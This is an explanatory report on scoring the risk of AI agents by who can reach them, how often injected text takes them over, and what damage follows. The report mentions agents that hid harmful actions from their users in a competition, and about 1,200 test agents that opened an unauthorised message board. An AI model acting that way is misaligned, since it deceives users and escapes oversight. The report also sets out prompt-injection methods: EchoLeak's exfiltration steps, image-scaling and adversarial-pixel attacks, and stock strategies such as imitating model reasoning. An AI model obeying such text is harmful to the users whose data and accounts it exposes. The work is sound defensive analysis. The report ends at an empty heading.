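# Risk scoring of AI agents by who can reach them and what they can do

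## What an agent risk score measures

An agent risk score measures how much harm could follow if an attacker took control of a particular AI agent. The agent consists of a large language model, the tools it can call (functions for tasks such as reading files, sending email or running code), and its permissions and settings. Organisations that run many agents can use these scores to decide which to fix first, which to restrict and which to allow into service. Most of the concern is about prompt injection, in which text or image content makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Someone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to use whatever access the agent has.

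### The loop and the shared channel

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. InfoQ (2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends its instructions and the user's message to the model, whose output may include a request for a tool call. The software runs the tool, adds the tool's output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message for the user. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending an email.

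Suppose a user asks an agent to read the day's supplier emails and draft replies. The prompt first contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model outputs a call to fetch the inbox, and the software adds the emails to the same text before running the model again. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets someone who controls only the data insert instructions.

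SQL injection, a flaw in databases, looks much like prompt injection. An attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database engine cannot confuse them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a sequence, and this mechanism does not distinguish instructions from data. David C accepts that developers can make attacks harder by labelling some text as data or training the model to prioritise certain instructions, but the underlying mechanism stays the same. His argument is against guaranteed protection and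 leaves open how rare successful attacks could become, which matters a great deal for risk scoring.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect one, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the agent will read later, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The project's README file contains a note telling the AI to download and run a program from the attacker's site. Both attacks use the same technique, but the second is more harmful because the assistant has a tool for running commands, which lets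 the attacker run code on the user's computer.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first it mostly meant people attacking the chatbot they were using. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, and described how an email assistant might spread an injection by forwarding it, as a computer worm does. They compared a model processing material it has retrieved from outside to a computer running a stranger's code, and that comparison has outlasted the products they tested.

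### Likelihood and consequence

NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general guide that predates AI agents, treats risk as typically a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad its effects would be. To estimate likelihood, assessors first judge the chance that somebody starts an attack, then the chance that an attack, once started, does harm.

For an agent under threat of prompt injection, the nearest counterparts are these. Reachability is who can put content in front of the agent, through which channels, and with how little effort or permission. The takeover rate is the chance that one hostile item, once the agent has read it, makes the agent carry out the attacker's instruction. On the side of consequence stands potential impact, often called blast radius: the harm a hijacked agent could do with the access it has. If all three came as real quantities, and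 none of them varied with the others, the sum would be simple:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = n \times p \times L$$

The expected annual loss is $npL$, where $n$ is the number of hostile items the agent reads in a year, $p$ is the takeover rate and $L$ is the average loss from one takeover. With invented figures of 10 items, a takeover rate of 2% and a loss of $50,000 per takeover, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

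In practice, the three inputs vary widely in quality. Researchers can measure the takeover rate directly or almost directly, as an attack success rate. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 domains in which an automated attacker writes the injections, it reports an average of 38.7% for GPT-5.4 without the paper's own defence. That rate is too high to ignore, but it describes one model against one collection of attacks, so a defender cannot assume it holds for a different agent.

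The number of hostile items, $n$, is much harder to estimate. It depends on which of the people who can reach the agent will attack it, and so on their motives and what else they could do with their time. For hostile threats, NIST advises considering the adversary's intent, capability and targeting, which for a newly installed agent mostly means informed guessing. The size of the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or draw something out of it) is easier to count, but it is not a reliable substitute for $n$, because an agent with a single public inbox may attract many attackers while one with many entry points attracts none.

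### The thing scored is a deployment

A risk score can't be worked out for a model on its own. The same model can run a chatbot that answers questions from public documentation and an agent that pays invoices. A successful injection makes the chatbot give bad answers, perhaps with a link to a scam site, which is a real but limited harm. The same injection could make the payments agent move money. For cases like the payments agent, David C's rule is that the impact equals the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Changing the model may change the takeover rate, but who can write to the agent and what it can access depend on its operators' choices.

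*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing agents in their actual setting, shows how much those choices matter. In its example, a lone developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to help run a booking service, including its customer email. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and send them out. The researchers rate this risk at 9, "very high", under default settings. The rating stays at 9 when the agent's command-line tool is confined to a sandbox with no network access, because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and the agent can also put the records in the address of an image that the Telegram chat app fetches automatically. Lowering the rating to 3, "moderate", requires a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on links in the agent's replies.

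Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of a successful injection as "high" throughout, because the agent has to read customer email, including the hostile message, and the model is no better at resisting it. All of the improvement comes from what happens after a successful injection. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, as they acknowledge, so the example doesn't measure how well the controls work. It does show why a score for the model alone would miss the improvement. It also shows why a rating of one flaw, such as a CVSS severity score for a software bug, differs from a rating of a whole agent.

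A deployment can also change without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* opens with a finance agent whose creator has left the company. The permission that person granted is still active, so the agent keeps reading suppliers' bank details and contract terms for a purpose that no longer exists. Every login is valid and nothing looks wrong. A risk score from the day of installation would be out of date, because the agent no longer has an owner or a job.

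### What a ranking is for

Help Net Security advises starting with the agents that combine sensitive data, broad permissions, exposure to outsiders, long-lived credentials and unclear ownership. It recommends routine first steps, such as cutting permissions, revoking stale access, naming someone responsible and writing down what the agent is for. A security team needs only a rough ranking for this purpose, and putting the fourth and fifth agents in the wrong order matters little if the team will reach both within the month.

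Approving an agent requires more from a score than ranking does, because the score must show whether the agent's risk is above or below a threshold. The safest of twenty agents may still be too dangerous to approve. Under NIST's risk guide, assessments should support decisions such as whether to authorise a system to operate. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and warn that lapses in managing an agent's privileges can turn the effect of a bug "from minor to catastrophic", as Biometric Update reported in *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. To follow the advice on tasks, organisations must decide what counts as low risk, which they can't do from a ranking alone. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a scheme for rating the add-on skills that people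 install in agents, uses a continuous score for ranking and a few broad severity labels for setting thresholds.

A third use is deciding how much to spend on a control. Even a good threshold isn't enough for this, because the buyer needs to know how much harm the control prevents, in the same units as its price.

### Order and amount

Whether a score can serve that last purpose depends on what kind of number it is. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. "High" is worse than "moderate" and "moderate" is worse than "low", but the distances between them are undefined, even if the words are replaced with 3, 2 and 1. People still multiply such numbers. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, sets its priorities by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. The 9 and the 3 in the OpenClaw example match the results of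 this method when three grades are numbered from 1 to 3.

When a risk score multiplies likelihood by impact, the ranking of two agents can depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose one agent has high likelihood and low impact, and another is moderate on both. If low, moderate and high are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the first agent scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the second scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the second ranks higher. If the grades are numbered 1, 2 and 5, which preserves their order just as well, the first agent scores 5 and the second still scores 4, so the first ranks higher. The ranking is the same under every such numbering only if one agent is at least as bad as the other on every factor and worse on at least one. For other pairs, it depends on a numbering that may have been chosen without much thought.

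Tables that turn grades of frequency and severity into a priority level have the same weakness. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a table can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Agents may well follow this pattern, since a careful organisation will give its most exposed agents the fewest powers.

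In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jack Jones argues that such a score is numeric but not quantitative, because it has no unit of measurement. The institute promotes the rival approach of estimating losses, so it has a stake in the argument, but the point about units holds. Jones objects to careless uses of simple ordinal ratings, not to the ratings themselves. NIST takes a middle position on scales from 0 to 100. It treats the difference between 36 and 70 as relatively significant and the difference between 70 and 71 as relatively insignificant, but says the values have no meaning outside the assessment that produced them. On that view, it is a mistake to compare a 70 from one scoring system with a 70 from another.

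Estimates of loss have a unit, dollars per year, so they can be added together and compared with the cost of a control. If one agent is estimated to lose $10,000 a year and another $5,000, the total is $15,000, and a control that costs $4,000 a year and halves the larger loss is worth buying because it saves $5,000. The same calculation can't be done for a control that lowers a rating from 9 to 3, because the real risk might have fallen by a third or by a factor of fifty.

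Scoring risk in dollars requires someone to supply the figures, and for most agents the frequency of attack and the size of the loss are guesses. NIST warns that a quantitative assessment is much less rigorous when it contains hidden subjective judgements. A dollar figure based on three guesses can be wrong by a factor of ten and still look more exact than a rating of "high" with a sentence of reasons. One remedy NIST suggests is to report a range instead of a single value, but a range that reflects the real uncertainty will often be too wide to rank several of the agents against each other.

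## Who can reach an agent

An attacker can reach an agent directly, by sending it requests as a user would, or indirectly, by putting text somewhere the agent will read it. Most published figures are for direct access, which is easier to measure because anyone can scan the internet for machines that respond. But more people can reach many agents indirectly, and internet scans do not detect that kind of access.

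### Direct access

Direct access depends on the network, the login and the kind of account. An agent's control panel may be reachable from any machine on the internet, only from the company's network, or only from the computer it runs on. A panel that strangers can reach may require no login, a fixed token or a personal login. If anyone can open an account with a throwaway email address, the agent is nearly as reachable as one with no login. Requiring an administrator to create each account for a named person restricts access much more.

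Attackers can sometimes reach an agent that accepts only local connections. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* describes a flaw in OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the booking-service example. An attacker could craft a link that stole the owner's access token. If the owner clicked it once, the attacker gained full control, even on machines that accepted no outside connections. A release of 29 January 2026 fixed the flaw, but most of the installations researchers found were running older versions.

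Some agents start work when an outside service sends a request to a web address (a webhook). Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in customers' systems over 12 weeks and found that 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and an outsider could still start roughly a quarter of those. An attacker gains much more if the software also copies the contents of the request into the prompt, because the attacker may then be able to control what the agent does. The published figures don't separate these agents from those an outsider can only start.

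### Counts of exposed systems

The internet-scanning company Censys found publicly reachable AI software at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The count covers 44 products, many of which are not agents. n8n, a workflow tool that can connect agents to other services, accounts for 113,926 of the addresses, more than two-fifths. Among n8n servers that report their version, 76.1% run one with at least one known flaw rated 9.0 or higher out of 10. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, cautions that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit these systems.

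OpenClaw is a more direct test because it is an agent. Its control panel first shipped on 5 January 2026, and six days later Censys found two exposed panels. By 31 January there were 21,639, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. The count reached 85,478 on 7 April, but Censys' October report gives a figure of more than 54,000. Most of the panels in the January scan required a token, so strangers could find them but not use them.

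SecurityScorecard, a security ratings firm, published its own count in February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. It also reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable and that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the host machine. If the 63% and the 12,812 describe the same thing, they are inconsistent, because 12,812 is 32% of the instances and 45% of the addresses. The 63% may include lesser flaws, but SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) calls the same 63% "exploitable", and neither article defines its term.

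SecurityScorecard's own page, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives a different figure, 35.4%. This matches the 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses reported in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*. This report therefore uses about a third, not 63%, as the share vulnerable to remote code execution. The share that a stranger could take over unaided may be even lower, because at least one known flaw requires the owner to click a link.

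A search for the panel's page title found 24,034 instances, and a later search for its icon found 40,214, of which 23,505 showed an active control panel. Some of the increase was probably real growth, and some may come from the change of method. SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw accepts connections from every network by default, but Censys says it accepts only local ones. Anyone assessing a particular installation can check its setting.

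### MCP servers

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. The agent's software gets each tool's name and plain-language description from the server and passes them to the model. Some servers run on the user's own machine and accept no outside connections. Others run as web services, and if one has no login, a stranger can call its tools without going through the agent.

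Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys only began scanning for them on 24 April, so much of that rise may reflect better coverage. Its scanner requested each server's list of tools but ran none. Judging by the tools' names, 687 services offered control of a computer, 411 handled logs and other monitoring data, 145 handled email and similar messages, and 642 stored memory for agents. A stranger who can write to an agent's memory store can plant text for the agent to read later, so an exposed server may also let strangers reach an agent indirectly. But a tool's name is weak evidence that the tool works or connects to a real system. One server appeared to hold a company's production keys, but Censys concluded it was most likely a decoy or a test.

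*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these servers require a login. The researchers took 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Most servers in a random sample of the open ones were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

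A server that uses OAuth can still have an insecure login. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. In 96.6% of them, there were flaws in dynamic client registration, a feature that lets an unfamiliar program sign itself up with the server. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account, in some cases after luring the user to a crafted link. The researchers tested only servers that support dynamic client registration and could be examined from outside, so the percentages may not hold for other OAuth servers.

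In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested a smaller set of servers in more depth. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 internet-facing MCP servers and audited 414, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a token or key, so 91.8% is not necessarily the share with no login, though Padilla's discussion at one point calls it the rate of "unauthenticated servers". Only one scan recorded how many servers needed no credential at all, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). In Zhou and colleagues' data, the equivalent shares are 70% without OAuth and 41% without any login.

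The share with no login matters most for reachability, and it was roughly a quarter in one study and two-fifths in the other. Neither study used a random sample. Padilla's audit left out servers that rejected every test request, which biases the 91.8% towards open ones. There is also a bias in the other direction, because some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess and so kept nobody out. Padilla also reports 687 tools that run commands without a login. The April scan by Censys covered a far larger population but found exactly the same number of computer-control services, so the 687 figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

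Exposure also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 were gone three days later. Attackers also act quickly, judging by the decoy servers that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs to observe them. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AI systems exposed to the internet have become attackers' fastest-growing target. *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (Infobae, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The first such attempt on a new decoy came after a median of 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024.

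An operator who leaves a vulnerable AI server open to the internet should therefore expect an attack within hours. The AWS counts don't measure $n$, the number of hostile items an agent reads in a year, because nearly all of these attempts target ordinary software flaws and involve no text for a model to read. Infobae describes one exception from August 2026, when an intruder tried to load false tool definitions into a decoy MCP server. The definitions included instructions for any agent that read them to send credentials to an outside machine. They never took effect, and AWS saw no agent use them.

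### Flaws at OpenClaw's entry points

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 into ten categories. Five of the categories are places where outside input enters, and these account for 280 of the advisories.

| Entry point | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the agent to its panel, channels and tools | 121 |
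| Message channels, such as Telegram, Discord and Slack | 119 |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 |
| Other text that the model reads | 11 |
| Messages from other agents | 1 |

Most of the other 190 concern later steps, such as filtering commands. The message channels are the most instructive for reachability. OpenClaw has separate code for each of 15 messaging services, and each separately checks whether a sender is on the owner's list of permitted contacts. These checks repeatedly relied on sender details that people can change on the service. An outsider could copy a permitted contact's details and get through, so a channel the owner believed was open to a few friends was open to anyone on the service.

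Skills are add-on instructions that OpenClaw loads into the prompt and treats as trusted. ClawHub, the skill marketplace, did not require a code review, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and the known total later reached 1,184. Anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, but an agent's owner still had to choose and install it.

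The figure of 11 for other text that the model reads does not show that prompt injection is rare, because advisories mostly record faults that developers can fix in code. A model's tendency to follow hostile text is usually not such a fault. Totals also depend on the counting rules. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed only a little over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April.

### Reach without an open port

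An internet scan finds only machines that respond to it. It misses agents behind firewalls, OpenClaw installations whose owners connect through a private tunnel, and MCP servers that run locally, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. Strangers can still send text to some of the agents it misses. For example, an agent that handles a company's public support inbox can run on a machine that accepts no incoming connections. Because the agent fetches the mail itself, anyone who knows the address can send it text, but a score based on open ports would rate it as unreachable.

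The same goes for other material that agents read, and it isn't always obvious who can write to it. Tickets often come from a public web form. A shared folder may be open to anyone with the link, and even a folder that only staff can edit will contain PDFs that suppliers wrote. Web server logs commonly record the address a visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor can set both to any text. An agent that searches the logs for errors therefore reads text from strangers, even though they don't have permission to edit the log file.

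An agent's memory can carry hostile text from one session to the next. OpenClaw, for example, adds earlier conversation to the prompt before each call to the model. Whoever runs an MCP server controls its tool descriptions and may change them after the user has approved the tool. Padilla's software flagged 47 of the 414 audited servers for possible tampering with tool names or descriptions, though Padilla treats this automated count as an estimate.

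Messages that appear to come from other agents may come from people. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, advertised 1.5 million of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled these accounts and that the site had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script. A researcher at Tenable, another security firm, posted there to see whether other people's agents would reveal information or run a command, and had "minimal success" but did draw out some information. In this informal trial, the agents were easy to reach but hard to control, which is a good reason to record who can reach an agent separately from how readily it obeys them.

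### Grading the sources

To grade an agent's reachability, an assessor first lists everything that can end up in its prompt. The assessor can start with the configuration and then check a sample of real prompts, which often reveals sources that people forget, such as logs and memory. The assessor then works out who can write to each source and grades the agent by the least trusted writer, because an attacker can choose the easiest way in. Five grades are usually enough.

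| Grade | Who can write to the source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anyone, unauthenticated | Public inbox, web form, web server log |
| 3 | Anyone who opens a free account | Social network, open skill marketplace |
| 2 | Outsiders whom staff have approved | Supplier portal, folder shared with a contractor |
| 1 | Any employee | Internal wiki, company chat |
| 0 | Named staff only | Developer's instructions, file that two administrators can edit |

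The same scale works for direct access, with "send requests to the agent" in place of "write to the source". The agent's overall grade is the highest grade on its list. The grades are not summed because the scale is ordinal.

The grade should reflect what the software enforces, regardless of what the owner intended. OpenClaw's lists of permitted contacts would have belonged at 0 or 2 if they had worked as intended, but in the faulty versions they belonged at 3 because anyone with an account on the messaging service could get past them.

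Two sources with the same grade can require very different effort from an attacker, so it helps to record how the content arrives. An email reaches the agent without the agent doing anything, but a web page has an effect only if the agent visits it. The attacker may therefore have to get the page into search results or guess which sites the agent uses. It also helps to record how often the agent reads the source, because this limits how many hostile items can get through in a year.

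### Chained reach

Agents also write things that other agents read, which can make a source more open than its permissions suggest. Suppose a stranger files a support ticket through a public form. Agent A reads it and puts a summary in an internal tracker, where only staff and agent A can write. Every morning agent B reads the tracker to plan the engineers' work. The tracker would be grade 1 based on its permissions alone, but it should be grade 4 because the stranger's words can reach agent B through agent A's summary.

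The general rule is that a source takes the highest grade among the people who can write to it and the material read by the agents that can write to it. If $g(s)$ is the grade of source $s$ by human permissions alone, its chained grade $g^*(s)$ is

$$g^*(s) = \max\Big(g(s),\ \max_{A \to s}\ \max_{t \to A}\ g^*(t)\Big)$$

where $A \to s$ means that agent $A$ can write to $s$, and $t \to A$ means that agent $A$ reads source $t$. To work this out, the assessor starts from the ordinary grades and looks for any source with a lower grade than something read by an agent that writes to it. The assessor raises that source to match, then repeats the search until nothing changes. Grades only rise and can't go above 4, so the process always ends. If agent B writes release notes for a third agent, the next pass raises those to 4 as well.

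In a company with many connected agents, this rule may put almost everything at 4. Those scores fairly describe who could reach each agent but overstate how easily they could do it. The hostile instruction has to get through agent A's summary and then work on agent B, and it may fail at either point. The operator can also prevent the attack by limiting what agent A passes on. If agent A can only pass on one of ten category labels, a stranger can't send agent B a sentence, so the assessor can leave the link out of the calculation. The stranger may still be able to cause trouble by getting a ticket the wrong label.

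Some links are hard to spot in an agent's settings. Arrakis Security found agents that could hand a task to another agent running under its own credentials, and others that sent content to an outside company's model and used the reply to decide what to do next. In both cases, the agent receives text from a system whose own sources the assessor may not have listed.

Agents may also create links that nobody set up. The evaluation group METR investigated an incident during security tests at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, meant to work in isolation, found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Help Net Security reported that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A map of the intended set-up would have shown no connection between them, so an assessor should also check the map against records of what the agents read and wrote.

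## How instructions hidden in documents and images take over an agent

Text that an attacker puts in front of an agent can do harm only if the model acts on it. The model can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because its task often requires following some of them. A coding agent follows the steps in a README file to install a program, and a support agent changes a delivery address when a customer requests it by email. The model has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow, and a prompt injection is an attempt to make it get this wrong.

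### Documents

An attacker can hide text from people by using white letters on a white page, a one-point font or a comment in a web page's code, but software that extracts text for a model often drops the formatting and passes on the words. In many cases the attacker doesn't need to hide the text, because few people read the last page of a supplier's terms or the notes field of an old customer record.

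A hidden instruction can ask for an action that looks routine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Marking emails as read is part of sorting an inbox, so a filter for unusual actions would be unlikely to catch the attack.

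Attackers put much of their effort into making the text look as if it came from someone with authority over the agent. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in a large public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful was to imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model might treat the attacker's conclusion as its own. This worked 4.3% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. Telling the model to switch off its safety checks worked 4.1% of the time, and offering rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, the AI security company that ran the competition, has since warned that attackers are using long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

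### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. The attack had four steps.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, which helped the email get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
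2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the attacker's email among the results and adds it to the prompt.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive details from the other material it has gathered and writes them into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically. The request for the image contains the address, and with it the details, which reach the attacker.

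The employee never clicked a link, opened an attachment or approved anything. Anyone who knew a work email address could have tried the attack, so the mail Copilot read was a grade 4 source even though only staff could use Copilot.

EchoLeak is better treated as a demonstration by researchers, since Microsoft said that no customers were affected, but The Tribune's *OrcaRouter Releases AI Threat Report 2026 and Makes Its Security Controls Free* (2026), a security vendor's press release, presents it as a real theft of corporate data. The press release also describes a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in which hostile text in a SharePoint field made Copilot email customer data to an attacker. A safety mechanism flagged that attack but didn't stop the email, so detecting an injection doesn't help much unless the detection also blocks the action.

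### Images

Many agents also accept pictures, and some work entirely from screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would. An attacker can put instructions into a picture as readable text, as text that appears only when software shrinks the picture, or as small pixel changes that contain no text.

The simplest method is to put the instruction in content the model can read. A model that can see reads the words in a scanned letter or a screenshot much as it reads typed words. A person may not notice pale grey letters on a white background, but they may still be clear to the model. Pictures can also carry an instruction without words, as in a rebus. In one demonstration NVIDIA describes, pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for a command to print "hello world". In another, a cat stood for the Unix command `cat`, which displays a file, and a rubbish bin stood for deleting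 one.

The shrinking attack depends on software that many systems use to reduce large pictures before the model sees them. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some pixels and discards the rest. If it cuts a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel in every 16. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can colour them to spell out a message and leave the rest alone. A person who opens the full-size picture sees a photograph with some speckling at most, but the model receives the message. Smoother methods blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to adjust more of them. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack on several Google products in August 2025. In one case, the firm got Gemini's command-line tool to send out a user's calendar data.

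Pixel changes exploit the model's own arithmetic. The model converts a picture into numbers and computes from them how likely each possible output is. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter those likelihoods, then adjust the picture in many small steps towards the output they want. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

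$$\max_{\delta}\ \log P(y^* \mid x + \delta,\ c) \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $c$ is the rest of the prompt, $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants and $\varepsilon$ is small enough that people won't notice. Aichberger and colleagues used this method in 2025 against agents that work from screenshots. They showed that an altered patch in a desktop background or a social media post could make such an agent open a malicious website. The calculation needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the attacker has to build the picture on a similar model and hope that it still works, which is much less reliable.

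### Why text filters miss images

A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious phrases can't find them in a picture until something converts the picture's contents to text. Running text recognition on every picture and filtering the result catches plainly written instructions, but NVIDIA points out that it fails against a rebus. It also misses a message that appears when the picture is shrunk, unless the filter checks the same shrunken copy that the model receives. It can't detect instructions hidden as pixel changes, because they contain no text to recognise.

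Pictures also give more people a way to reach the agent. Suppose a company's booking system lets customers upload a photo but restricts every text field to a fixed list of choices. Customers can't write instructions to an agent that reads only the text fields, but they can upload a picture of an instruction to one that works from screenshots. Web pages have the same problem on a larger scale. In the screen-based tests that Dziemian and colleagues designed, the attacker controlled places such as a sidebar or an advertisement while the rest of the page was genuine. The least trusted writer for an agent that works from screenshots may therefore be an advertiser, or anyone whose message appears as a notification.

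### The Gray Swan competition

Dziemian and colleagues' competition was a large public test of how often attackers can take over an agent. The British and American government AI security institutes and several AI companies took part in the research. NIST calls these attacks "agent hijacking" in its description of the work. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

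Each scenario gave participants a conversation between a user and an agent, with one blank in something the agent had read, such as an email or a code comment. Participants filled in the blank and watched what the agent did next. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which a program checked, and its final reply gave the user no sign of it, which a language model judged.

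The headline figures understate how often the models followed the hidden instructions, because the second condition excludes attempts in which the model carried out the harmful action but did not conceal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in a little over half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed it in fewer than a quarter of the attempts in which it carried out the action. This report counts those attempts as takeovers even if the agent tells its user afterward, since telling the user does not undo an action such as sending the payroll file to a stranger. By that definition, Opus 4.5's takeover rate is nearer 2% than 0.5%.

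In another respect, the competition made attacks easier than usual, because attackers could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The attempts also came from people of very different skill, many of whom were still experimenting. The rate per attempt averages all these attempts, so it doesn't give the chance that one well-prepared email will work.

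Attacks also succeeded at different rates against different kinds of agent: 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.13% against agents that worked from screenshots and 2.51% against coding agents. Within these categories, rates differed widely between models. Screen-based attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost twice its rate with tools. Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable to screen-based attacks, but only 1.1% of them succeeded.

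The choice of attacks changes the success rate at least as much. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on every model. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts had succeeded in the competition, and 2.5% succeeded in the rerun. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 8.5% to 45%. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, 4.7% succeeded against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate for Opus 4.5 thus varied about ninefold with the attacks and the definition of success. Many attacks that had worked once also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

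### Newer models

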